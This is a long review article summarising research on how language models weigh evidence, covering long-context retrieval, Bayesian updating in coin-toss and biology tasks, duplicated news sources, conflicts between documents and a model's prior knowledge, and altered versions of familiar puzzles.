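Scores also varied with the type of question. The 18 systems averaged 70 percent on questions where several clues pointed to the same answer, 61 percent on questions that required comparing two cases, and 49 percent on questions about what would have happened if events had gone differently.

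Chen and colleagues checked that strong readers could answer the questions when given only the relevant passages, so the questions are not simply too hard. But those readers did not have to choose the passages, so WildTrace can't show whether models lose points by choosing the wrong passages or by reasoning worse in a long context.

### Finding one fact and comparing two

For the strongest current models, the position of a single fact in a text no longer explains much of the failure to find it, at least in texts of a few thousand tokens. These models also seem to rarely miss a clearly stated fact entirely. The best-supported explanation is that performance gradually declines when a model has to combine passages from a long text. It is less certain that length itself worsens these models' reasoning, because the clearest evidence comes from two small models released in 2024.

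Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, caution that a model that accepts long inputs may not use them well. Their leaderboard uses five tasks from benchmarks that go beyond a basic needle-in-a-haystack test.

A needle test is easier than a search for contradictions because the question helps the model find the answer. A question about the valve's condition shares words and meaning with the entry that describes it, which tends to raise that entry's score. A request to find any contradiction doesn't identify either of the conflicting statements, and there are a huge number of possible pairs. Without cues from the question, the relevant token's score may have a smaller lead over the others. In the dilution formula, reducing that lead from 8 to 2 lowers the token's weight among 1,000 others from 75 percent to 0.7 percent.

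Two contradictory statements can be easier to connect when they mention the same thing. If one entry says a valve was sound and a later one says it leaked, the mention of the valve may lead the model back to the first entry. An entry about rising pressure in a pipe has a weaker connection to that first entry. Even the comparisons in WildTrace are easier than making this connection, because the question describes both episodes.

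A model that reliably finds facts may still fail to compare them. If a model finds any given sentence 99 percent of the time, and its misses are independent, it will find both sentences in a conflicting pair 98 percent of the time. It must then detect the conflict and report it to the user.

Much of the failure to report contradictions has little to do with length. Even in Östling and Kurfalı's shortest texts, GPT-5.2 usually gave only one of the two conflicting names.

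## Do models give counterevidence the right weight?

After a model finds an observation that conflicts with its answer, it still has to adjust the answer by the right amount. For most documents, nobody can calculate that amount because nobody knows exactly how reliable each source is. Researchers have therefore built problems in which Bayes' theorem gives the correct answer as a number, to measure how far models' answers are from it.

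### Coin tosses

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models records of a coin with an unknown chance of heads. An ideal observer who starts with a uniform prior treats every possible chance of heads as equally likely. If n tosses come up heads in a share π of cases, and m further tosses do so in a share κ, the Beta-binomial model gives the probability of heads on the next toss:

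P(heads) = (1 + nπ + mκ) / (2 + n + m)

The 1 and the 2 represent the uniform prior, which counts for as much as two earlier tosses, one of them heads.

Suppose 32 tosses include 24 heads (75 percent). The observer puts the chance of heads at 25/34, or about 74 percent. Eight more tosses then bring only two heads (25 percent). The estimate falls to (1 + 24 + 2) / (2 + 32 + 8) = 27/42, or about 64 percent. An observer who used only the eight new tosses would have estimated 30 percent.

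How firmly an observer should hold a first answer depends on how much evidence is behind it, which the answer alone does not show. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 50 percent, but one more head raises the first estimate to 60 percent and the second only to 51. Li and colleagues therefore measured how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to each model. They presented 64 tosses, either one by one or as a summary of the counts, and then added 16 new ones. The old evidence should have been worth 64 tosses in both forms.

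Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters treated the record as if it contained 20 to 53 tosses when it was written out and 9 to 151 when it was summarised. The correct number was 64, and the largest models came no closer to it than the smallest. All nine gave the written-out record too little weight, so the new tosses shifted their estimates too far.

A summary of the earlier tosses could make the same model give new evidence too little weight. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Qwen3.8-27B gave the written record the weight of 38 tosses and the summary the weight of 151. If the old tosses were 75 percent heads and the new ones 25 percent, the right answer would be 65 percent. An observer who weighted the old tosses as Qwen did would say 60 percent after the record and 70 percent after the summary.

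The wording of the question also mattered. After a source reported a chance of heads, Llama 3.1 8B did not revise that figure at all when asked about a hundred tosses. When asked about the next toss, it gave the report as much weight as 54 tosses. An ideal observer would give the same answer to both questions.

Li and colleagues argue that these models keep no tally of the evidence behind an answer and instead estimate it again each time from the text. Their results with reasoning support this. When they reasoned before answering, three of the models wrote down the old and new counts, and then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses appeared as a record or a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer reflected the wrong count. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both the record and the summary a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary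 only 55 to 73 percent of the record's weight.

This affects assistants that compress old conversations to save space. The compressed version may lead to the same answer as the full conversation but make that answer easier or harder for later evidence to overturn.

### Experimental results and trial testimony

Real evidence rarely comes with exact probabilities. Igoe and colleagues, who found that models changed their biological forecasts by more than the results justified, measured the excess without them. In each case, they gave a model a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in one type of cancer cell, then showed it up to 16 related experimental results, one at a time. If a model updates by the right amount, hypotheses whose odds it doubles should turn out to have twice the odds of being supported.

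The researchers summarised this comparison as a slope. A slope of 1 means that updates are the right size on average, and a lower slope means that they are too large. Every model's slope was below 1. Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning had the lowest, at 0.13. When it multiplied the odds by ten, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less.

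Models also misjudged which results mattered. In the drug cases, the untrained models gave too much weight to summaries of activity across the whole genome, which are only indirect evidence about a single gene. Opus 5 gave these summaries more weight than specific measurements. All the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way. In studies of inherited traits, they gave too much weight to indirect evidence about the same genetic variant. These errors are measured against biologists' rankings of relevance, not a calculation.

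Igoe and colleagues also tested whether updates add up. On a logarithmic scale, the combined effect of a supporting result and a refuting one should equal the sum of their separate effects. Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning missed this sum by 7.54 decibans, a factor of about 5.7 in the odds. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because the rule holds only if the two results are independent given whether the hypothesis is true, and experiments on related drugs may not be.

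The order of the results should not change the final probability, so any effect of order is an error. Models gave earlier results extra weight, but this effect was much smaller. In one version of Qwen trained on the task, it was about 1 deciban, a factor of 1.26 in the odds. Letting the model reason before it answered reduced the effect by about half a deciban.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used testimony from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Models played the court and received the evidence in three rounds. Large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came fairly close to Bayesian updating without being told to, and the order of the evidence affected them only partly. Small models were less consistent. But the main comparison was a correlation with approximate Bayesian answers, and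 a model could score well on that even if every update was twice as large as it should be.

Cheng and colleagues also describe a formula by the economist David Grether that separates two kinds of error. In odds form, it is:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

Bayes' theorem is the case where both exponents are 1. If β is above 1, the observer reacts too strongly to new evidence, and if it is below 1, too weakly. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise a belief from 50 to 80 percent, but an observer with β at 2 raises it to 94 percent. If α is above 1, the observer gives too much weight to the earlier belief. Because the exponents are separate, one observer can misweigh both the earlier belief and the new evidence.

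### Defending an answer and giving it up

Gemma 3 12B made both errors in an experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then read that another model had agreed, disagreed or given no visible answer. The researchers had invented this second model and gave it a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

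When Gemma was shown its first answer and given no advice, it never changed that answer. Its final confidence was also about 21 percentage points higher than an ideal observer's would have been. Its first answer contained no new information about the city, so the extra confidence was unjustified.

Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, it lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as an ideal observer would have. When the answer was visible, the ratio was still 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing it. Gemma gave supporting advice about the right weight, with a ratio of 1.095.

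These averages show how a model can be both stubborn and pliable. Suppose that Gemma is 75 percent sure, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. The odds fall from 3 to 3 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.29, so confidence should drop by about 19 points to 56 percent. If Gemma cannot see its first answer, its confidence drops 2.58 times as far, to about 27 percent, and it changes its answer. If it can see its first answer, its confidence rises by 21 points and falls by about 38, ending at roughly 58 percent. The two errors nearly cancel, so measuring only the final confidence would reveal little error.

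When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 85 percent of cases if its first answer was hidden from it, but in only 39 percent if that answer was visible. With its first answer hidden and an adviser described as no better than chance, Gemma still switched more than half the time when its initial confidence was below about 77 percent. Some of those switches would have happened without advice, because the model had to choose again from scratch.

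To test whether Gemma was merely copying its visible answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes displayed the wrong answer as its own. Gemma abandoned the displayed answer in 74.5 percent of those cases, compared with 8.8 percent when the answer was really its own, so it was not simply copying. GPT-4o and o1-preview also defended visible answers. These models are old, and Queen and Zou's retest of 50 findings classed the finding that models give up correct answers under challenge as expired.

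Repetition is another form of pressure. Marvin Slepian's team repeated false statements to seven older models during long conversations, according to the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026). GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false claims, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement within a conversation.

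A user's first statement may carry some information, but repeating it adds almost none, so the evidence doesn't justify these reversals. All seven models were easier to mislead about obscure topics. This is partly reasonable, since someone who knows little about a subject should give more weight to other people's claims.

Two of the study's other results are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the most persuadable, mainly because the researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic replies. Four models corrected all their errors when given a second chance, but a model that reversed itself whenever it was questioned would get the same score.

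### Copies that pass for confirmation

The right weight for a lone dissenting source depends on how many independent sources oppose it. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that there can be far fewer independent sources than documents. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, 18.9 percent nearly duplicated an article from another outlet. Most of the duplicates they examined resulted from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

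They then asked four models to judge false claims about invented people, so that the models had to rely on the reports. The table shows what percentage of the 80 false claims each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| Phi-4 14B | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
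| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Accepting a single report is not necessarily a mistake, because most news reports are true and the models could not check these. But Llama and Phi-4 clearly erred by accepting claims much more often after seeing three copies of a report than after seeing one. The number of outlets explains part of this increase. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and Phi-4 accepted 62 percent.

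Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most strongly to the note about a shared source, but it overcorrected. Three copies of one story provide as much evidence as a single report, so the model should have accepted about as many claims as it did with a single report, which was 64 percent. With the note, it accepted none. It seems to have treated the note as a reason to reject the claim, when the note only removed the apparent confirmation.

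For the smaller models, removing copies before the model reads them works better than adding a note. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each group of copies. Phi-4 had accepted 57 to 67 percent of the lies. With copies removed, it accepted 9 percent of the lies that spread through plain copies. However, the text-matching program used to find copies missed every article that a language model had reworded. A second program, which checked whether a report mentioned any new names, found most of the reworded articles but only 17 percent of the derivative articles that occur naturally in the news.

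Sources can also be partly dependent, as when two reporters interview the same witness separately. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this on cases that each had an exact answer. Two sources each issued three reports, and each report was right 65 percent of the time. The prompt stated how strongly the errors within a source were related.

Suppose that a claim starts at even odds and that one source's three reports all support it, each with a 65 percent chance of being correct. If the reports' errors are independent, the odds that the claim is true are (0.65/0.35)^3, or about 6.4 to 1, which is a probability of 87 percent. If the reports are copies, the probability is 65 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the three reports count as much as 1.7 independent ones, and the probability is 74 percent.

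Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched these values almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level. It treated three pure copies as about 2.9 independent reports, which would give a probability of 86 percent instead of the correct 65 percent. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. The two successful models used some reasoning and the other two did not, so the gap may come from reasoning as well as model size. The prompt also stated the degree of dependence, which real documents almost never do.

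Shao and colleagues also tested a common remedy, an instruction to count each source only once. Opus and Sol followed it exactly, so they discarded good evidence when the reports were independent, and their answers went from nearly perfect to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Haiku less accurate when reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. Anyone who adds such an instruction therefore needs to know how dependent the sources are and how the model behaves without it.

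### How the evidence is divided

The way software divides a text into records can change how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence for one side of a question, either as one record or as four. Splitting text from one source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

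Part of this effect came from the headings and labels that come with extra records. When Liu and colleagues kept these identical and changed only the position of the words, the effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points, and in a quarter of the comparisons it was not clearly different from zero. In a further test with invented products, the effect reversed for two models. Splitting a single source lowered its influence on Mistral 7B, and merging separate sources raised their influence on Qwen3 8B. Qwen's result depended heavily on the order of the records, so an engineer cannot correct for grouping with one fixed adjustment.

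The pumping station's file contains one inspection record and nineteen copies of it. If a search system returned every entry separately, that inspection would have twenty chances to influence the answer, while the leak entry would have only one.

Some questions have more than one right answer, and a model may give only the best-documented one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 questions with one to three valid answers each. One to three documents support each valid answer. Each question also has up to two documents with false information and up to two that are irrelevant or of poor quality. In one example, the documents give Michael Jordan's year of birth as 1963 (correct for the basketball player), 1956 (correct for a professor of the same name) and 1998 (false). A good reply gives both valid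 years and leaves out 1998.

The best exact-match score from an existing method was 32.6 out of 100, with Llama 3.3 70B. All the existing methods did worse as support for the answers became more uneven. Wang and colleagues tried giving each document to a separate copy of the model, so that a lone document would first be considered apart from the others that outnumbered it. The copies then debated, and a further model call combined their answers. This reduced the losses from uneven support but did not remove them. The tests used Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini, all released in 2024.

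The opposite policy, always protecting rare information, is no safer. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a study of groups of models that share a memory, concludes that neither rarity nor relevance is a good default for deciding what to keep. It recommends preserving the balance of evidence between the options, and warns against presenting the number of models that stated a fact as support for it when the models' sources are not independent.

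### Recognising reliability without using it

A model may correctly identify the more reliable source and still not act on that judgment. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 scenarios with disagreeing sources. Models that were almost equally good at identifying the more reliable source differed greatly in how they used that judgment. When the researchers swapped the two sources' track records, some models barely changed their choices and others reversed them completely.

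Prompts helped some models more than others. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, restating the facts about reliability made the models more sensitive to them. Adding a principle for weighing the evidence increased that sensitivity by 39 and 47 percentage points compared with giving them only a structured list of the evidence. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters showed no comparable gain.

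*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a similar gap in newer models. The models listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict, and they could answer that the evidence conflicted. When that was the correct verdict but a model gave a one-sided one, it had usually listed evidence for the other side. This was true of 18 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 27 one-sided verdicts and 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33.

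### A test that needs no correct answer

Exact answers are unavailable for most real questions, so the *Martingale Score* (2025) measures entrenchment without them. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian observer cannot expect to become more confident. An observer who expects new evidence to raise a belief from 80 to 85 percent should already hold it at 85 percent. New evidence may then raise or lower the belief, but on average these changes cancel.

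To calculate the score, researchers record a model's belief before and after it reasons or reads new evidence, across many questions. They then fit a straight line:

change in belief = a + b × initial belief

The score is the slope b of the change in a model's rating against its first rating. If claims the model first rates at 80 percent rise to 85 on average, and those it first rates at 20 percent fall to 15, the slope is (5 − (−5)) / (80 − 20), or about 0.17. A positive slope means that the model's ratings tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which suggests that it favours evidence that supports its first rating.

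A model that ignored all evidence would have a slope of zero, the same as an ideal observer's, because its beliefs would never change. A model that held some conclusions too firmly and gave up others too quickly could also score near zero. A positive slope can occur even if the model weighs new evidence correctly, because good evidence will strengthen first guesses that point the right way but are too cautious. The score is therefore most useful alongside a test with known answers.

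### Training models to update

Several groups have used training to try to improve how models update their beliefs. Qiu, Sha and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* (2026) that a method called Bayesian teaching enables language models to reason probabilistically. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to follow stated rules for changing beliefs, including Bayes' theorem and Grether's formula. The training reduced the error in the models' beliefs by 26.5 percent on rule settings not used in training.

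Igoe and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-30B-A3B for stating probabilities close to the eventual outcomes. Its slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89, close to the ideal of 1, and its error in combining a supporting and a refuting result fell from 7.54 decibans to less than 1. Another version, trained as a classifier with a single numerical output, made the most accurate forecasts overall but had a slope of only 0.41, which shows that a model can forecast accurately and still update by the wrong amount.

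The benefits only partly carried over to new fields. When the researchers trained the classifier on two of the three biological fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities remained well calibrated, but it became much worse at telling which hypotheses the experiments would support.

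## When does prior knowledge override the text?

When a question is about an invented coin or person, a model has little to rely on except the text. Most real documents, however, cover subjects that appeared in the model's training data, and some contain statements that seem improbable given that data. The model should accept such a statement if it reports a real exception, but not if it is a mistake. For example, a drug reference might give ten times the usual maximum dose because someone typed an extra zero, or because the entry covers an unusual use of the drug.

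A test with only false documents can't show whether a model distinguishes false documents from correct ones, because a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore also counted cases where the model was wrong and the document was right.

### Documents with altered values

ClashEval tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, with and without a document that contained the answer. It then altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. For example, it multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names slightly, heavily or comically, so that Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

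One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to the document's figure when that was 30 or 45, but kept its answer of 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. It therefore accepted a plausible error as well as the right answer. It rejected the two most extreme values, but also 12, which is closer to 20 than 45 is.

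Overall, models adopted a document's answer less often the further it was from their own, and less often when they had assigned their own answer a high probability. The table shows how often each model adopted a false answer when its own was right, and a correct answer when its own was wrong.

| Model | Adopted a false answer | Adopted a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
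| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 overrode their own correct knowledge more than 60 percent of the time, although the paper's abstract gives this figure for models in general. Claude Opus adopted false answers about half as often as GPT-4o but accepted corrections just as readily, so a model can become more resistant to errors without rejecting more corrections. All six models date from the first half of 2024.

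A false document can also help a model answer correctly. GPT-4o answered from memory that a man was born in Kharkiv, which was wrong. When given a document that comically changed his real birthplace, Simferopol, to "Simpsonsopolis", the model answered "Simferopol".

Some of the benchmark's reference answers look wrong. One gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic speed skating record for 10,000 metres, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h.

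### Why studies found both stubborn and yielding models

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that the same models sometimes followed the text and sometimes kept to their prior knowledge. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Each model first answered questions from memory and wrote a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. For example, if a model had answered that Demis Hassabis was chief scientist of Google DeepMind, the new passage said it was Jeff Dean.

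Models usually accepted a passage that contradicted their own answer when it was the only evidence they saw. When they also saw a passage that supported their answer, they tended to keep it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. If two opposing passages are equally credible, they cancel out, and an ideal observer keeps its original belief.

Earlier researchers created false documents by swapping one name for another, which can produce absurd text, such as a claim that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." when given this text. Models therefore seemed to rely on prior knowledge in tests that used swapped names but to follow the text in tests that used fluent passages.

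Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such studies disagree because they put models in different situations, or regimes:

1. The model sees a single document and a question. Its trust depends mainly on how coherent the document is.
2. The model's own knowledge and a conflicting document are both in play, for instance because the model has already answered. Its trust depends mainly on how well it knows the fact.
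3. The task specifies which source to use, and this instruction largely decides the answer.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions, such as who directed a film, each with one false sentence that named someone else. The study used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. The table shows how often models gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
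|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

When the false sentence appeared alone, four of the models almost always accepted it, even for famous subjects. Llama accepted it less often, partly because some of the sentences were impossible, such as the claim that the father of the American politician Rand Paul was an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC.

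Fame mattered more once a model had given its own answer. Jeripity Venkata estimated the effect with a logistic regression for each model:

ln(odds of accepting the false answer) = a + β × ln(page views + 1)

The estimates of β ranged from −0.38 to −0.50. For Claude it was −0.39, so a tenfold increase in page views multiplies its odds of accepting a false answer by 10^−0.39, or about 0.41. If Claude accepts 95 percent of false answers about an obscure film, it should accept about 76 percent about a film with a hundred times as many views. The estimate for Gemini is the least certain, and it is not statistically significant under some ways of counting replies that gave neither answer.

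Models' resistance to a document did not detectably depend on how often editors had revised the subject's entry in Wikidata, an online database. An earlier study had found that models resist documents differently when the facts in question change over time. The new test can't rule this out, because the fact it tested, a film's director, does not change.

It is less clear that a model's commitment to its first answer caused the extra resistance. GPT-5.5 accepted 98 percent of the false answers when a single message quoted its earlier answer, and 84 percent when the earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation. But the second version also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may explain part of the difference. In the earlier latitude experiment, Gemma defended its own visible answers, which suggests that commitment also plays a role.

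Instructions had the largest effect. All five models gave the false answer every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely gave it, but Llama and DeepSeek still did so at least half the time.

An instruction to rely on prior knowledge would also block true corrections. Every sentence in this test was false, so the results don't show how often that would happen. But it could happen often, because without a document the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly.

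The three regimes fit the earlier results. According to Jeripity Venkata, models kept their trained answers about 47 percent of the time in a study that swapped names, but adopted the document's answer about 96 percent of the time when they read a single fluent passage by Xie and colleagues. The proposed explanation is that the fluent passages were more coherent. This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it by varying coherence, and the earlier studies also used different models. In another study, models that read 50 to 100 passages relied on memory less than 4 percent of the time, perhaps because so much evidence outweighed what they knew.

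### When the right answer is improbable text

Prior expectations can also distort an answer even when the input is unambiguous. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, attribute this to training. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, so they should make more mistakes when the correct answer is an improbable string of words.

One test of GPT-4 used rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. To decode "Naanguba", a reader changes N to A, a to n, and so on, which gives "Annathon". GPT-4 wrote "Annabeth", a more familiar name. In the same sentence, it decoded the cipher text for "Copyright" as "Prophetic".

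Bayes' theorem shows how this can happen:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right measures how well a decoding fits the cipher, and the second measures how probable the decoding is as text. For a perfect decoder, every wrong decoding has a fit of zero, so the second term can't affect the result. If a model is slightly unsure of the letters, some wrong decodings have a fit above zero.

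Suppose the fit favours "Annathon" by 20 to 1, but "Annabeth" is 1,000 times as probable in ordinary text. The model then favours "Annabeth" by 50 to 1. If the fit favoured "Annathon" by 100,000 to 1, the model would favour "Annathon", the correct answer, by 100 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should follow this pattern, not that models calculate these two terms.

GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of high-probability sentences correctly but only 13 percent of low-probability ones. It reversed lists of words with 97 percent accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53 percent when it was not. The least probable sentences were shuffled words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", so the gaps are probably smaller in ordinary documents.

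Unusual tasks caused errors too. GPT-4 correctly converted 328 from Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying it by 9/5 and adding 32. When it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, often matching its performance on common ones. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens on improbable answers. A model that can run code could avoid this problem by decoding the message with a short program, whose output doesn't depend on how common the words are.

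A model's preferences are easiest to see when the text contains no evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally likely, yet each model favoured some over others.

### Altered versions of familiar puzzles

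A well-known puzzle creates a strong expectation about its answer, and changing one detail can make that answer wrong. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 such puzzles trivial with small edits. In the original version of one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. With these numbers, they can never all become the same colour. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

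All ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. GPT-4o solved 75 percent of the originals and 20 percent of the easy versions. To test whether the familiar wording caused the errors, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy versions with the same logic in a new setting, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. Every model they tested on the rewritten puzzles did better, with GPT-4o rising from 33 to 52 percent and o3 from 75 to 80 percent, so similarity to the original puzzle had caused some of the errors.

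Two other studies found similar failures. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that they often repeated the solution to the original puzzle. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), a subtle change to a simple Chinese school problem often reduced accuracy by more than 60 percent.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of mistake in newer models. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Across 30 riddles, nine models answered 84.9 percent of the originals correctly but only 50.7 percent of the altered versions. A group of 100 adults did better on the altered versions (80.5 percent) than on the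 originals (50.5 percent).

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86 percent of the altered riddles, GPT-5.4 solved 43 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35 percent. The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

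Some of these errors are easier to excuse than they seem from the scores. Many of the altered riddles still ended with "How is this possible?", which implies a trick. People who type a familiar riddle with one detail changed may also have misremembered it. A helpful model would answer the question as written and mention the familiar version.

Familiarity also affects reasoning about documents. *MemoReason* (2026) compared nine models on real documents and on versions in which names and other details were replaced with fictitious ones. All nine reasoned significantly worse on the fictitious version when the replacements changed the correct answer to a question, but only three did when the answer stayed the same.

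### Does longer reasoning help?

Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so their results don't show whether it would have helped. A test by Malek and colleagues suggests that it often helps. The four reasoning models they tested (o1, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) solved 60 to 74 percent of the 97 easy versions, while the six other models solved 18 to 49 percent.

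But the reasoning models were also newer or stronger in other ways. Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning version are more closely matched. On the 64 easy puzzles used in the rewording test, Flash solved 53 percent and the reasoning version only 36 percent.

*BrainBench* (2026) also has mixed results. A Claude Opus model with extended thinking did best on questions that exploit default assumptions, at 87 percent. On questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with extended thinking did worst, at 47 percent, while the much older GPT-4o mini scored 73 percent.

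Reasoning can give a model more opportunities to override what it has read. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models often overrode clearly stated conditions in altered versions of competition maths problems and well-known puzzles. It identifies three patterns: accumulating interpretations of the problem, treating the input as unreliable, and attending to only part of the instructions.

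Reasoning seems most useful when it gives a model an independent way to check the answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models under group pressure. Reasoning before answering raised resistance to the group by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 points on questions models could work out for themselves, but made little difference to either on questions that depended on recall.

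This suggests that reasoning should help more with altered puzzles, which a model can solve from the text, than with altered doses. A model can't derive a dose, so it has to judge whether to trust the source.

### Weighing the claim and its source

A good policy takes into account how improbable a claim is and how likely its source would be to make that claim if it were false. Suppose a model recalls a maximum dose of 30 mg for some drug. It gives 45 mg a 5 percent chance of being the true limit and 300 mg a 0.01 percent chance. A document then gives one of these two figures. If the source gets a share e of its doses wrong, and a tenth of its errors would produce that particular figure, the likelihood ratio for the figure is:

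(1 − e) / (0.1 × e)

A careful reference work with errors in 0.5 percent of its doses has a ratio of 1,990, and a forum with errors in 20 percent has a ratio of 40. Multiplying each ratio by the prior odds gives the probability that the figure is right:

| Source | Gives 45 mg | Gives 300 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Reference work | 99% | 17% |
| Forum | 68% | 0.4% |

With these invented numbers, the model should accept 45 mg from the reference work and treat the same figure from the forum as uncertain. If the reference work gives 300 mg, the model should suspect a misprint but not dismiss the figure, because it still has a 17 percent chance of being right.

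By this standard, it may have been reasonable for GPT-4o to accept 45 mg in *ClashEval*. The altered text came from a medical reference site, and the model could not have detected that researchers had changed the number. The benchmark's error rates therefore include some mistakes that a careful reader would also make. But Claude Opus made far fewer mistakes on the same questions, so many were avoidable.

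Fluent writing is weak evidence that a text is reliable, since ChatGPT wrote convincing passages for false answers. Independent confirmation is better evidence, and so is an explanation of why the case is unusual. A typo such as an extra zero rarely comes with an explanation, although someone who sets out to deceive can invent one.

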